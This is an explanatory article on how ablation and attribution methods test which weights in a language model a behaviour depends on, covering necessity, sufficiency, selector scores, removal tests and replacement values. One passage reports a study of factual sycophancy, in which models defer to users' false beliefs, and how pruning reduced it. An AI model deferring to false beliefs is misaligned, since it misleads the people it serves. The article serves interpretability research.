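# Necessity and sufficiency of model components: what removing the most relevant weights shows about where a language model's behaviour is stored

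## What deleting or keeping part of a model can show

Ablation means switching off part of a neural network, usually by setting some of its numbers to zero, to see what changes. Researchers use it on language models to find out which parts produce a given behaviour, such as recalling a fact, making a verb agree with its subject or refusing a harmful request. They often score every part for relevance and then delete the parts with the highest scores. If the model breaks, it evidently needed those parts. This alone does not show that those parts store the behaviour, although that is a common interpretation. How much the result shows depends on what the experimenter deleted, what they kept and what they compared the result with.

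In a recent test of this kind, *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) at the research group Lexsi Labs compared seven scoring rules on five models. They describe the weights that the better rules pick out as "sufficient" and "specific", and state that they did not test whether those weights are necessary. Other researchers use the same words for different experiments, so the words need definitions first.

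### Weights, rows, heads and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities using weights, which are numbers set during training. Most weights sit in matrices. A matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers y by the rule y = Wx + b, where b is a list of constants called biases. Each row of W produces one output number. For example, a row (2, −1) with a bias of 0 turns the input (3, 4) into 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. Eswar and colleagues delete a row by setting it and its bias to zero, which makes its output 0 for every input.

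Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In the usual picture, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. The components are attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") blocks, which work on one token position at a time and contain thousands of neurons each. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) explains that each MLP neuron corresponds to one row of the matrix that leads into the block and one column of the matrix that leads out. The row determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the column determines what it then adds to the stream. Pythia-1b, a small research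 model, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

The effect of zeroing a row therefore depends on which matrix it is in. Zeroing a row of the matrix that leads into an MLP block turns off one neuron, but zeroing a row of the matrix that leads out removes one of the block's outputs, to which all the block's neurons may contribute.

### Perplexity

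To measure the general damage from a deletion, researchers usually report perplexity. They run the model over a text of N tokens and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens ).

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in an even choice among four tokens. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 gives every token 1/50,000, so its perplexity is 50,000 on any text.

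A damaged model can do worse than uniform guessing by putting nearly all of its probability on wrong tokens. The small models that Oskin trained successfully have perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7. For Llama-3.1-8B, uniform guessing would give a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000, but the model reached 8.3 million after Eswar and colleagues deleted the 30% of rows that one scoring rule ranked highest. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a rise shows that the model predicts worse but not which ability it has lost.

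### Necessary, sufficient, specific

The basic definitions compare the intact model M, M without the set S of components under study, and S alone with everything else switched off.

A set of a model's components is a *necessary set* for a behaviour if the model loses the behaviour when the set is deleted, and a *sufficient set* if the set alone shows the behaviour. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, tested for both in bigram prediction, which is guessing the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia-1b they found a set of 0.17% of the weights, not counting those that encode and decode tokens. When they zeroed all the other weights in the layers, the model's surprisal at each token (the negative log of the probability it gave that token) correlated at 0.959 with that of a true bigram model. When they instead deleted the set from the full model, the model produced incoherent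 text that repeated a single frequent token, whereas deleting a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

Chang and Bergen acknowledge that the two results concern different behaviours. Their set is sufficient for crude one-token prediction and necessary for reasonable prediction in general. The set was also not tested entirely alone, because they left the token encodings and some scaling weights in place. With only those, the correlation was 0.628, so the set supplies much of the match but not all.

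Finding that a set of components is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour shows where the behaviour is stored only if the set is small. The whole model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, and a necessary set stays necessary when idle components are added to it. In one small model, Oskin found that deleting the 13 components that contributed most to a typical prediction, out of 46,080, changed that prediction. A set of just eight could produce the original prediction with every other component at that token position set to zero, while eight random components never did so in 115 attempts. The model processed the rest of the text normally, so the eight components were sufficient on their own only at that position.

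Deleting any large set does some harm, so a claim of necessity needs a matched control: a random set with the same number of components, of the same types or from the same layers. Li and Subramani build the control into their measure:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of M.

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the control set and 35% without S, the necessity of S is 0.5.

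Showing that an effect is specific takes a further comparison, and papers differ on which one. Eswar and colleagues call an effect specific if zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer doesn't reproduce it. This rules out the possibility that the effect depended only on which layers the rows were in. Li and Subramani study circuits, small sets of components that supposedly carry out one task. They call a circuit specific if deleting it harms its task more than deleting other tasks' circuits does. Components that every task relies on would easily pass the first test but fail the second.

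### Three uses of "sufficient"

The definition above, in which S alone produces the behaviour, is the strictest in common use. It is also hard to test, because models are not trained to run with nearly everything switched off.

Many researchers transplant activations, the numbers a component outputs during a run, and leave the rest of the model working. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Louvre prompt while replacing some of its activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the transplanted activations were sufficient to restore the Colosseum answer. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain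 the answer Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the effect of the transplant. It uses sentence pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" and measures the gap G, the model's log probability for "is" minus its log probability for "are". Sufficiency is the fraction of the difference in G between the two sentences that a transplant reproduces. If G is 3 for the singular sentence and −3 for the plural, and a transplant from the plural run lowers the singular sentence's G to 0, sufficiency is (3 − 0) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5.

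Transplanting a component's output can restore a behaviour without revealing which earlier components contributed to it. In a made-up circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, an attention head carries "Nobel" forward to the word "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two and predicts "Prize". Transplanting the neuron's output alone restores the prediction because that output already includes the head's contribution. A transplant can also restore a behaviour even when the model doesn't need the transplanted part. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), transplants restored a skill in 19 of 32 cases, but averaging out the coordinates from which a simple classifier could detect the skill left accuracy unchanged in all 32.

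Eswar and colleagues use "sufficient" in yet another sense, calling a set of rows sufficient if *deleting* it is enough to cause the intended change. The clearer name for this is a sufficient edit. When the change is a loss, such as a collapse in text prediction, the edit shows that the model needed the deleted set as a whole. It doesn't show that the model needed each row, or that a different deletion would have avoided the loss. When the change is a gain, the edit doesn't show that the new behaviour needed the deleted set at all. When Eswar and colleagues deleted rows, the models began to refuse more requests, and those refusals must have come from what was left of the model.

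### Two units, four wirings

Suppose a behaviour depends on at most two units, A and B. Either one may be enough (A or B), both may be required (A and B), or the behaviour may depend on only one of them. The table gives the outcomes of four tests in each case.

| Test | A or B | A and B | A only, B idle | B only, A idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | works | fails | fails | works |
| Delete B | works | fails | works | fails |
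| Delete both | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Keep only A | works | fails | works | fails |

No single test identifies the wiring. If the behaviour survives the loss of A, A may contribute nothing or B may compensate for its loss. If the behaviour fails without A, A may produce it alone or only together with B. Deleting both units gives the same result in every column, so it can't distinguish between the wirings, and deleting thousands of rows at once may have the same problem. Keeping only A gives the same result as deleting B because the toy model contains nothing else. In a real model, keeping only A would also remove whatever supplies its input.

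Heimersheim and Nanda use the same or/and example to compare the two directions of transplant. Putting a healthy A into a run where both units are corrupted restores the behaviour under "or" but does nothing under "and". Corrupting A in a healthy run does nothing under "or" but breaks the behaviour under "and". The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) therefore recommends transplanting into the corrupted run to find redundant parts, and into the healthy run to find parts that must work together.

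Deleting A and B separately and reading the two results together settles the matter in the toy example, but this approach scales badly. Oskin's model with 46,080 components has more than a billion pairs, and testing pairs is not enough either. Suppose the behaviour needs either A and B together or C and D together. Deleting A changes nothing, and keeping only A does not produce the behaviour, so A appears to be idle even though it is half of a working mechanism. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called a part like A an INUS condition, which *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections in Norway* spells out as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

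Several candidates may pass both tests. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a study of a toy network, found multiple subcircuits with perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. The study distinguished between them by testing everything outside each candidate, including whether the rest of the network could restore the behaviour without it. One set of units then scored highest, but different ways of connecting those units still tied.

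### Being needed and holding the information

Ablation results tend to blur the differences between a part that is needed for everything, a part that is needed for something specific, and a part that stores information. A record player illustrates these differences. It needs its power supply to play any record. Many 45-rpm singles have a large centre hole and also need a plastic adapter to play properly. The adapter is needed specifically for singles, but the music is in the groove, so a part can be specifically needed without storing anything. A part can also store something without being needed. A household with two copies of a record can break one and still hear the song, although the broken copy held the song as fully as the other.

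Biologists make a related distinction between permissive and instructive causes. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, illustrate it with a car. Removing either the petrol or the accelerator pedal keeps the car from moving. Pressing the pedal harder makes the car go faster, but filling a half-full tank does not, so the pedal is instructive and the petrol permissive. Telling the two kinds of cause apart therefore requires increasing each one as well as removing it.

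### The same argument in neuroscience

The logic of ablation comes from lesion studies, which infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do when it is damaged. The limits of that inference have long been disputed. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes Grobstein, who concluded from the work of Karl Lashley and others that a lesion can prove a circuit sufficient for a behaviour but never necessary. An animal that still performs the behaviour shows that the remaining tissue is enough, but one that fails may do so because the damage has disturbed a distant region that could otherwise have supported the behaviour. The review accepts this argument where patients recover with time or where other regions can substitute, but holds that researchers can infer necessity where the link between lesion and symptom is stable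 across time and individuals.

In 2018 Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued in the *Journal of Neurogenetics* that biologists misuse the phrase "necessary and sufficient", which appears in about 3,500 papers a year according to Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). In their example, a retina cannot develop without the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*, but other genes must also be present, so *eyeless* is not logically sufficient. They proposed "indispensable and inducing" instead. Anderson and Sternberg replied that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, removing a gene's function and adding it, and that nobody takes it to mean that a gene would work on its own.

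The reply is persuasive about usage, but it is a weaker answer to Gomez-Marin, who argues in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* that "to intervene is not to explain". On this view, an experimenter who can switch a behaviour on and off has learned which intervention is enough under particular conditions, but may still not know how the animal produces the behaviour. Grace Lindsay makes a milder version of the point in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*: "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim."

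Some of these difficulties do not arise with language models, because an experimenter can restore the deleted weights exactly and repeat the test without waiting weeks for healing. The results still depend on the conditions of the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a transplant result holds for the prompts in the experiment and does not extend to behaviour outside them. The experimenter must also choose whether to replace a deleted output with zero, an average or a sample from another run.

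Anderson and Sternberg also acknowledge that when silencing a population of neurons stops a behaviour and activating the same population starts it, different neurons within the population may be responsible for the two results. They recommend saying that the neurons are necessary and sufficient "as a population". The same caution applies when researchers delete 30% of a language model's rows. The result shows the effect of deleting the whole set, and any individual row in it may have contributed a great deal or nothing.

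## How weights are scored before removal

The selector is the rule that determines which rows are deleted. It gives every component a relevance score and ranks the components for removal. Some selectors use only the weights, and others also need a sample of text. Those that require the most computation use attribution, which traces how much each component contributed to the model's output on that text. Eswar and colleagues computed their text-based scores on 128 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each, then ranked all of a model's rows together. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking has 1,376,256 entries.

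The table lists their seven selectors and one simpler attribution score, weight times gradient, which they did not test.

| Selector | Score of row i | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | random number between 0 and 1 | none |
| Magnitude | mean of abs(W_ij) over inputs j | no text needed |
| Wanda | sum over j of abs(W_ij) × RMS(X_j) | forward passes |
| Mean activation | mean of abs(y_i) over tokens | forward passes |
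| Weight times gradient | sum over j of −W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | gradients accumulated along a path from zero | 16 backward passes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | share of the output's relevance, passed back layer by layer | about one backward pass |
| Consensus | average of the row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients | both of the above |

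Here W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and RMS(X_j) is the root mean square of input j, a measure of its typical size. L is the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens, so perplexity is exp(L). A forward pass runs the model on a text. A backward pass then computes each weight's gradient ∂L/∂W_ij, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes.

### Scores from weights and activations

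Random scores serve as a control. Scoring by magnitude assumes that larger weights matter more, which is reasonable if all inputs are about the same size. In large language models, input sizes differ greatly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, cite earlier work that found a few internal features about 100 times larger than the rest. In their example, a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ is the smaller weight but x₁ is by far the larger input. Pruning by magnitude would remove w₁, although removing w₂ would change the output less. Their method, Wanda, therefore multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input.

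Wanda, designed by Sun and colleagues, removes single weights and compares each weight only with others in the same row, a restriction they describe as crucial. Eswar and colleagues delete whole rows, so they add up the weight-input products along each row and compare the totals across the model. Longer rows tend to have higher totals. In Llama-3.1-8B, a row of the matrix leading out of an MLP block has 14,336 weights, while a row of the matrices leading in has 4,096. If all weights and inputs were the same size, the longer row would score 3.5 times as high. Poor results for this adaptation are therefore weak evidence against the original method. When Sun and colleagues used the original method to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B, mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%, compared with 46.9% when they removed weights by magnitude.

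Mean activation uses the size of the row's actual output, so it accounts for inputs cancelling each other out. None of these scores measures what later layers do with the output. *Wanda++* (2025) keeps Wanda's product and adds gradient information.

### Weight times gradient

Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w. If the loss kept changing at its current rate all the way to zero, the change in loss would be

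ΔL ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w.

For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2, the predicted increase in loss after removal is 1. This is a first-order estimate because it uses the slope of the loss and ignores its curvature.

In *Low-Rank Prune-And-Factorize for Language Model Compression*, Ren and Zhu (2023) compared magnitude with a first-order score added up over training. They tested both on two classification tasks using BERT, which predates today's large language models. With only 10 to 25% of the weights left, the first-order method retained about 97.6% of the model's performance, and magnitude did much worse. Ren and Zhu conclude that even a small weight can have a huge influence on the output.

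In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) study the same score as a measure of importance in its own right. They prove that multiplying a weight by (1 + ε), for small ε, changes the loss by about −ε times the score, so the score measures how sensitive the loss is to relative changes in the weight. Deleting a weight means setting ε = −1, which is not small, so the theorem does not guarantee that the score predicts the effect of deletion.

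For a single token, and leaving out the bias, the scores along a row add up to −y_i × ∂L/∂y_i, where y_i is the row's output and ∂L/∂y_i is the sensitivity of the loss to that output. Three invented rows, each receiving the inputs (10, 1), show how much this sensitivity matters.

| | Row A | Row B | Row C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.4, −4) |
| Magnitude | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
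| Wanda | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Output y | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| ∂L/∂y | −0.5 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Weight times gradient | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Magnitude and Wanda rank the rows C, B, A, while weight times gradient ranks them A, B, C. Row C has the largest weights, but the contributions from its two inputs cancel, so deleting it changes nothing on this token. Row A has the smallest weights, but the loss is five times as sensitive to its output as to row B's. The result depends on the text. If the second input were −1, row C would output 8, but its Wanda score would not change.

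### Integrated gradients, LRP and the consensus

A gradient measured at one point can be misleading when a function levels off. Suppose f(x) = x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, so value times gradient is 0 too, although setting x to zero would remove the whole output. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual value x:

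IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches the actual loss of output. Eswar and colleagues also use a zero baseline and approximate the integral in 16 steps. In the example, 16 evenly spaced midpoints would give a score of about 0.94.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Several sets of mathematical requirements single out this method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline.

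LRP starts with an amount of relevance at the output and distributes it backwards through the layers. It is designed to keep the total constant. In the simplest version, each input to a unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the unit's output. If a unit has relevance 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to its output of 6, the inputs receive relevance 2 and 1. Eswar and colleagues use AttnLRP, a variant with rules for attention.

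Their consensus selector is a Borda average, named after a voting method that adds up ranks:

score = ½ × (rank under LRP / N + rank under integrated gradients / N),

where N is the number of rows and rank 1 is the most relevant. They reason that the two methods are likely to fail in different places. Averaging ranks hides strong disagreement, however: a row that one method ranks first and the other ranks last gets the same score as a row that both place in the middle. The consensus also isn't independent evidence for the two rankings from which it is computed.

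The two families of selectors often disagree in real models, as they do in the invented rows. On Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues found that rank correlations between the three attribution selectors and magnitude, Wanda and mean activation ranged from −0.58 to −0.30. A correlation of −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. On Qwen3-8B the correlations ranged from −0.43 to 0.04, so the rankings are not reversed in every model.

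### When thousands of weights go together

A first-order score estimates the effect of removing one weight from an otherwise intact model. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) explain what can go wrong when many weights are removed at once. They study factual sycophancy, a model's deference to a user's false beliefs. They score every weight on the intact model, then delete 1,000 together without recomputing the scores.

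To first order, the effects simply add up, so the predicted change in loss is the sum of the individual scores. A second-order calculation adds two terms:

ΔL ≈ sum of scores + ½ Σ w²H_ww + ½ Σ wvH_wv,

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different deleted weights w and v. H_wv measures how much the gradient for w changes as v changes. The first new term corrects for curvature along each weight separately, and the second captures interactions between weights. Because of these interactions, two weights with low scores can have a large joint effect, and two with high scores can be partly redundant.

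The "and" and "or" wirings from the previous section show both errors. Let a and b be the outputs of two units, both equal to 1, and let f be the strength of the behaviour.

| | A and B: f = ab | A or B: f = a + b − ab |
|---|---|---|
| First-order score of each unit | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted loss from deleting both | 2 | 0 |
| Actual loss from deleting both | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated-gradients score of each unit | ½ | ½ |

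When either of two units is enough to produce a behaviour ("or" wiring), first-order scores rank both at the bottom because each can replace the other, yet deleting both abolishes the behaviour. Integrated gradients give scores that add up to the right total, but the scores are the same when the behaviour needs both units ("and" wiring). They therefore don't show whether deleting one unit would abolish the behaviour or leave it intact.

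Deleting only a few weights doesn't avoid the problem, because even a small set can lie in a direction in which the loss curves sharply, as Shapira and colleagues note. Datta and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest scores and, separately, those with the lowest (most negative) scores. By the first-order formula, the second deletion should have reduced the loss, but both made the models collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. Deletions based on weight or gradient alone did not cause the same rapid collapse. The tests measured accuracy rather than loss, but a collapse is still hard to reconcile with the predicted improvement.

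Shapira and colleagues use the scores only to choose weights, and they measure every effect by deleting those weights. Their 1,000 weights are fewer than a single row of Llama-3.1-8B contains. Eswar and colleagues delete 30% of that model's rows at once, or about 413,000 rows, so there is even less reason to expect the individual scores to add up to the total effect.

### Protecting weights that other tasks need

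A weight that supports sycophancy may also support other things the model does. Shapira and colleagues therefore give each weight two scores, using a method called Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning. The pruning score is the average of −w × ∂L/∂w over 512 examples in which the model gave in to the user, where w is the weight and L is the loss on the sycophantic answer. Deleting a weight with a high pruning score should make that answer less likely. The preservation score comes from 512 other examples, half neutral factual questions and half general instructions. It averages the absolute value of the same quantity, because a change in either direction could do harm. A weight with effects of +0.3 and −0.3 on two examples would have a signed average of 0 but a preservation score of 0.3.

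Within each matrix, the method first excludes from removal the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. This protects about 840 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and about 350,000 across Llama-3.1-8B. The method then converts the pruning scores of the remaining weights to percentile ranks within each matrix, pools the ranks across matrices, and deletes the 1,000 weights that rank highest.

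The percentile step puts matrices with very different score ranges on the same scale, but it also selects roughly the same fraction of weights from every matrix. The method therefore largely determines how the deleted weights are spread across layers, so their spread can't show which layers the behaviour is concentrated in.

This protection covers only the abilities that the preservation examples use. After the deletion, the models were less sycophantic and performed about as well as before on standard benchmarks. But they also revised their answers less often when a reliable source corrected them, and the preservation set had no examples of such corrections.

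### General ability or one behaviour

The same formula can rank weights for different purposes, depending on the text and the quantity whose gradient it uses. If it uses the loss on Wikipedia text, a high score indicates that a weight matters for predicting ordinary prose. A high score from the loss on sycophantic answers indicates that a weight matters for producing those answers, but this may be only because the model needs it to read the question and write a reply.

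Researchers can separate a behaviour from this shared processing by scoring each row on two matched sets of prompts, one that elicits the behaviour and one that does not, and subtracting the second score from the first. Eswar and colleagues do this with harmful and harmless requests to find rows related to refusal. They also subtract a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text. A row that general language depends on can still be deleted if the difference between its two scores is large enough, which the fixed cut-off in the sycophancy study would not allow.

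A contrastive score subtracts a row's score on one set of prompts from its score on another, so it favours rows whose role differs between the two sets. A row that scores 0.9 on both sets has a contrast of 0, while a row that scores 0.3 on one and 0.1 on the other has a contrast of 0.2. The second row ranks higher although the first contributes more to the behaviour. The ranking can therefore miss rows that the behaviour needs but other tasks also use.

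## The removal test, step by step

If a relevance ranking is right, deleting the top-ranked parts should do much more damage than deleting the same number from the bottom. The removal test checks this by making both deletions and comparing the results. Researchers first used it to check explanations of image classifiers, where the parts were pixels, and later applied it to words and weights.

### From pixels to words to weights

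Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heatmaps, which colour the pixels of an image by their relevance to a classifier's decision. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by relevance. They then replaced the pixels in the top square with random values, did the same to the next square, and continued for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They called this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. After each step they recorded f, the classifier's score for the class it had originally chosen, and they averaged the drop over all the steps:

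AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum of [f(x₀) − f(x_k)] for k = 0 to L,

where x_k is the image after k replacements and L is the number of steps. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the AOPC is (0 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7)/4 = 0.375. A better ranking makes the score fall sooner, which increases the average.

Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the highest AOPC on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Heatmaps from plain gradients did worse than a random order on one collection, which the classifier was not trained on.

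DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, applied the same idea to words. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its chosen answer on text x, and let r be the words that a scoring method selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the selected words and 0.8 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good selection has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues selected the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results.

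They also computed both measures for random scores. On one dataset, the words that received the most attention from the model had only slightly higher comprehensiveness than random words, at 0.105 compared with 0.081, and their sufficiency was worse, at 0.583 compared with 0.487 (lower is better). Without this comparison, the comprehensiveness of 0.105 might suggest that the words mattered.

Researchers had long done half of the test on weights through pruning, which makes models smaller by deleting the lowest-scoring weights. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues used attribution scores to prune image networks and transformers in 2024, and to prune small language models and find circuits in them in 2025. Eswar and colleagues delete weights from both ends of the ranking and use the results to compare selectors. Unlike deleting a pixel in the pixel test, which changes one input, deleting a weight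 changes the model's response to every input, so the ranking has to hold across many texts.

### The procedure

Eswar and colleagues test each selector as follows:

1. Score every row, using a sample of text if the selector needs one.
2. Put all the rows in a single ranking.
3. Set the top k% of rows to zero at once, without retraining.
4. Measure perplexity on separate text and accuracy on a set of tasks.
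5. Restore the weights and repeat for other values of k.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 from the bottom of the ranking, an order called least-relevant-first, or LeRF.

The removal test measures perplexity at 19 values of k, from 0 to 90%, on 256 test passages. It leaves out the matrices that encode and decode tokens (words or pieces of words), because each row belongs to one token and deleting a row would remove that token from the vocabulary. Testing all seven selectors takes three to nine hours per model on a single processor.

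To compare the two orders, they subtract one perplexity from the other at the same k:

validity gap = perplexity after most-relevant-first removal − perplexity after least-relevant-first removal.

A large positive gap means that the model depends more on the rows at the top of the ranking than on those at the bottom.

### What the two orders test

Deleting the most relevant rows first tests whether the model needs those rows as a group, while deleting the least relevant rows first tests whether the remaining ones are enough. DeYoung and colleagues' two measures correspond to these two orders, because keeping only the top 10% of words is the same as deleting the bottom 90%.

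However, the shares kept differ greatly. The sufficiency measure in *ERASER* keeps at most half of the words and as few as 1%. If a language model still works after losing the bottom 30% of its rows, this shows only that the other 70% are enough. That is useful for pruning but weak evidence for localisation, the claim that a behaviour depends on a small part of the model. By contrast, the set that Chang and Bergen found sufficient for bigram prediction had 0.17% of the weights.

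Which ranking does better can also depend on which of the two orders is used. Suppose a behaviour needs row C and at least one of rows A and B, while row D does nothing. The table compares two rankings of these rows.

| Rows deleted | Ranking C, A, B, D | Ranking A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | fails | works |
| Top two | fails | fails |
| Bottom one | works | works |
| Bottom two | works | fails |

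The ranking that starts with C is better, because C is the only row necessary for the behaviour. The experimenter can detect the difference between the rankings by deleting one row from the top or two from the bottom, but not by deleting two from the top or one from the bottom.

Such conflicts also occur in practice. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared eight scoring methods for images using six types of network and four datasets. The ranking of the methods changed with the network, the dataset and the direction of removal, but was much more stable across stages in the training of a single network. The best selector for one model may therefore not be the best for another.

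### Choices that change the answer

**The share removed.** Deleting too few rows may miss redundant parts, while deleting too many destroys the model whichever rows are chosen. The result can also change abruptly with the share removed. On Gemma-3-12B, deleting the 10% of rows that Wanda ranked lowest left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, but deleting 15% raised it to about 15,000. Which selection method looked better also depended on the share. Integrated gradients did worse than Wanda at 10%, with a perplexity of 57, but far better at 15%, with 69.

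An experimenter can delete a model's rows all at once or in stages. If the ranking is fixed, deleting 30% of the rows leaves the same model either way. The result changes only if the experimenter recomputes the scores between stages. Samek and colleagues replaced squares of an image one after another, but kept the original ranking throughout.

In the "A or B" wiring from the previous section, both units have a first-order score of 0, but deleting A raises B's score to 1. A stepwise procedure that recomputes scores would then keep B, while deleting the lowest-scoring units all at once would remove both and abolish the behaviour. Recomputing every row's score after each deletion would take a lot of computation in a model with more than a million rows, which is one reason to delete in one step.

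**The replacement value.** An experimenter who removes a component's output must put something in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare these options:

| Method | What replaces the output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the component's average output |
| Resampled | its output on another input, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual | its output on a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names |
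| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage on average |

Removing a component can cause damage in two ways. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the current input. "Spoofing" occurs when the replacement carries false information, which can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Suppose a component outputs 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the other half, and we measure damage as the squared difference between the original output and its replacement. Replacing the output with 0 causes average damage of (81 + 121)/2 = 101. Resampling, which uses the component's output on a randomly drawn input, causes 2, because half of the draws match the original and the other half are off by 2. Replacing the output with the mean, 10, causes 1. All three replacements remove the information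 about which kind of input the model received, so 100 of the 101 units of damage under zeroing come from using zero instead of the mean.

Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. They replaced the output of each attention head and MLP block with zero and, separately, with the optimal constant. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Much of the damage from zeroing a component may therefore come from the zero itself rather than from the missing information. These figures are for whole heads and blocks, so they don't show how large the effect is for single rows.

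Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant has a drawback too, because it can make an important component look unimportant. If a component outputs 10 for every input, replacing its output with 10 does no damage, even though later layers may depend on that constant and would break if it were zeroed. Zeroing tests whether the model works without any of the component's output, whereas a constant replacement tests only whether it works without the part that varies with the input.

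When models are badly damaged, accuracy understates the differences between them and perplexity exaggerates them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't fall much below chance, so it barely distinguishes a model with a perplexity of 5,000 from one with a perplexity of 5 million. Their perplexities differ by a factor of 1,000, although neither model is of any use. Eswar and colleagues point out that some of the perplexities they report for the highest shares of weights removed are the largest numbers the software could represent.

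Both measures compare the model with the correct answers. Li and Janson instead compare the damaged model's predictions with those of the intact model. A common way to do this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q),

where p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the damaged model's. Suppose the intact model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the damaged model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If the first token comes next, perplexity at that position falls from 2 to 1.1, as if the deletion had improved the model. The KL divergence is 0.51, which correctly shows that the deletion changed the model's behaviour.

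### Damage from an unfamiliar state

Spoofing is one form of a more general objection to removal tests. A network learns to handle the inputs and internal states that occur in training. Deleting a part can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and it may then fail even if the deleted part carried nothing important.

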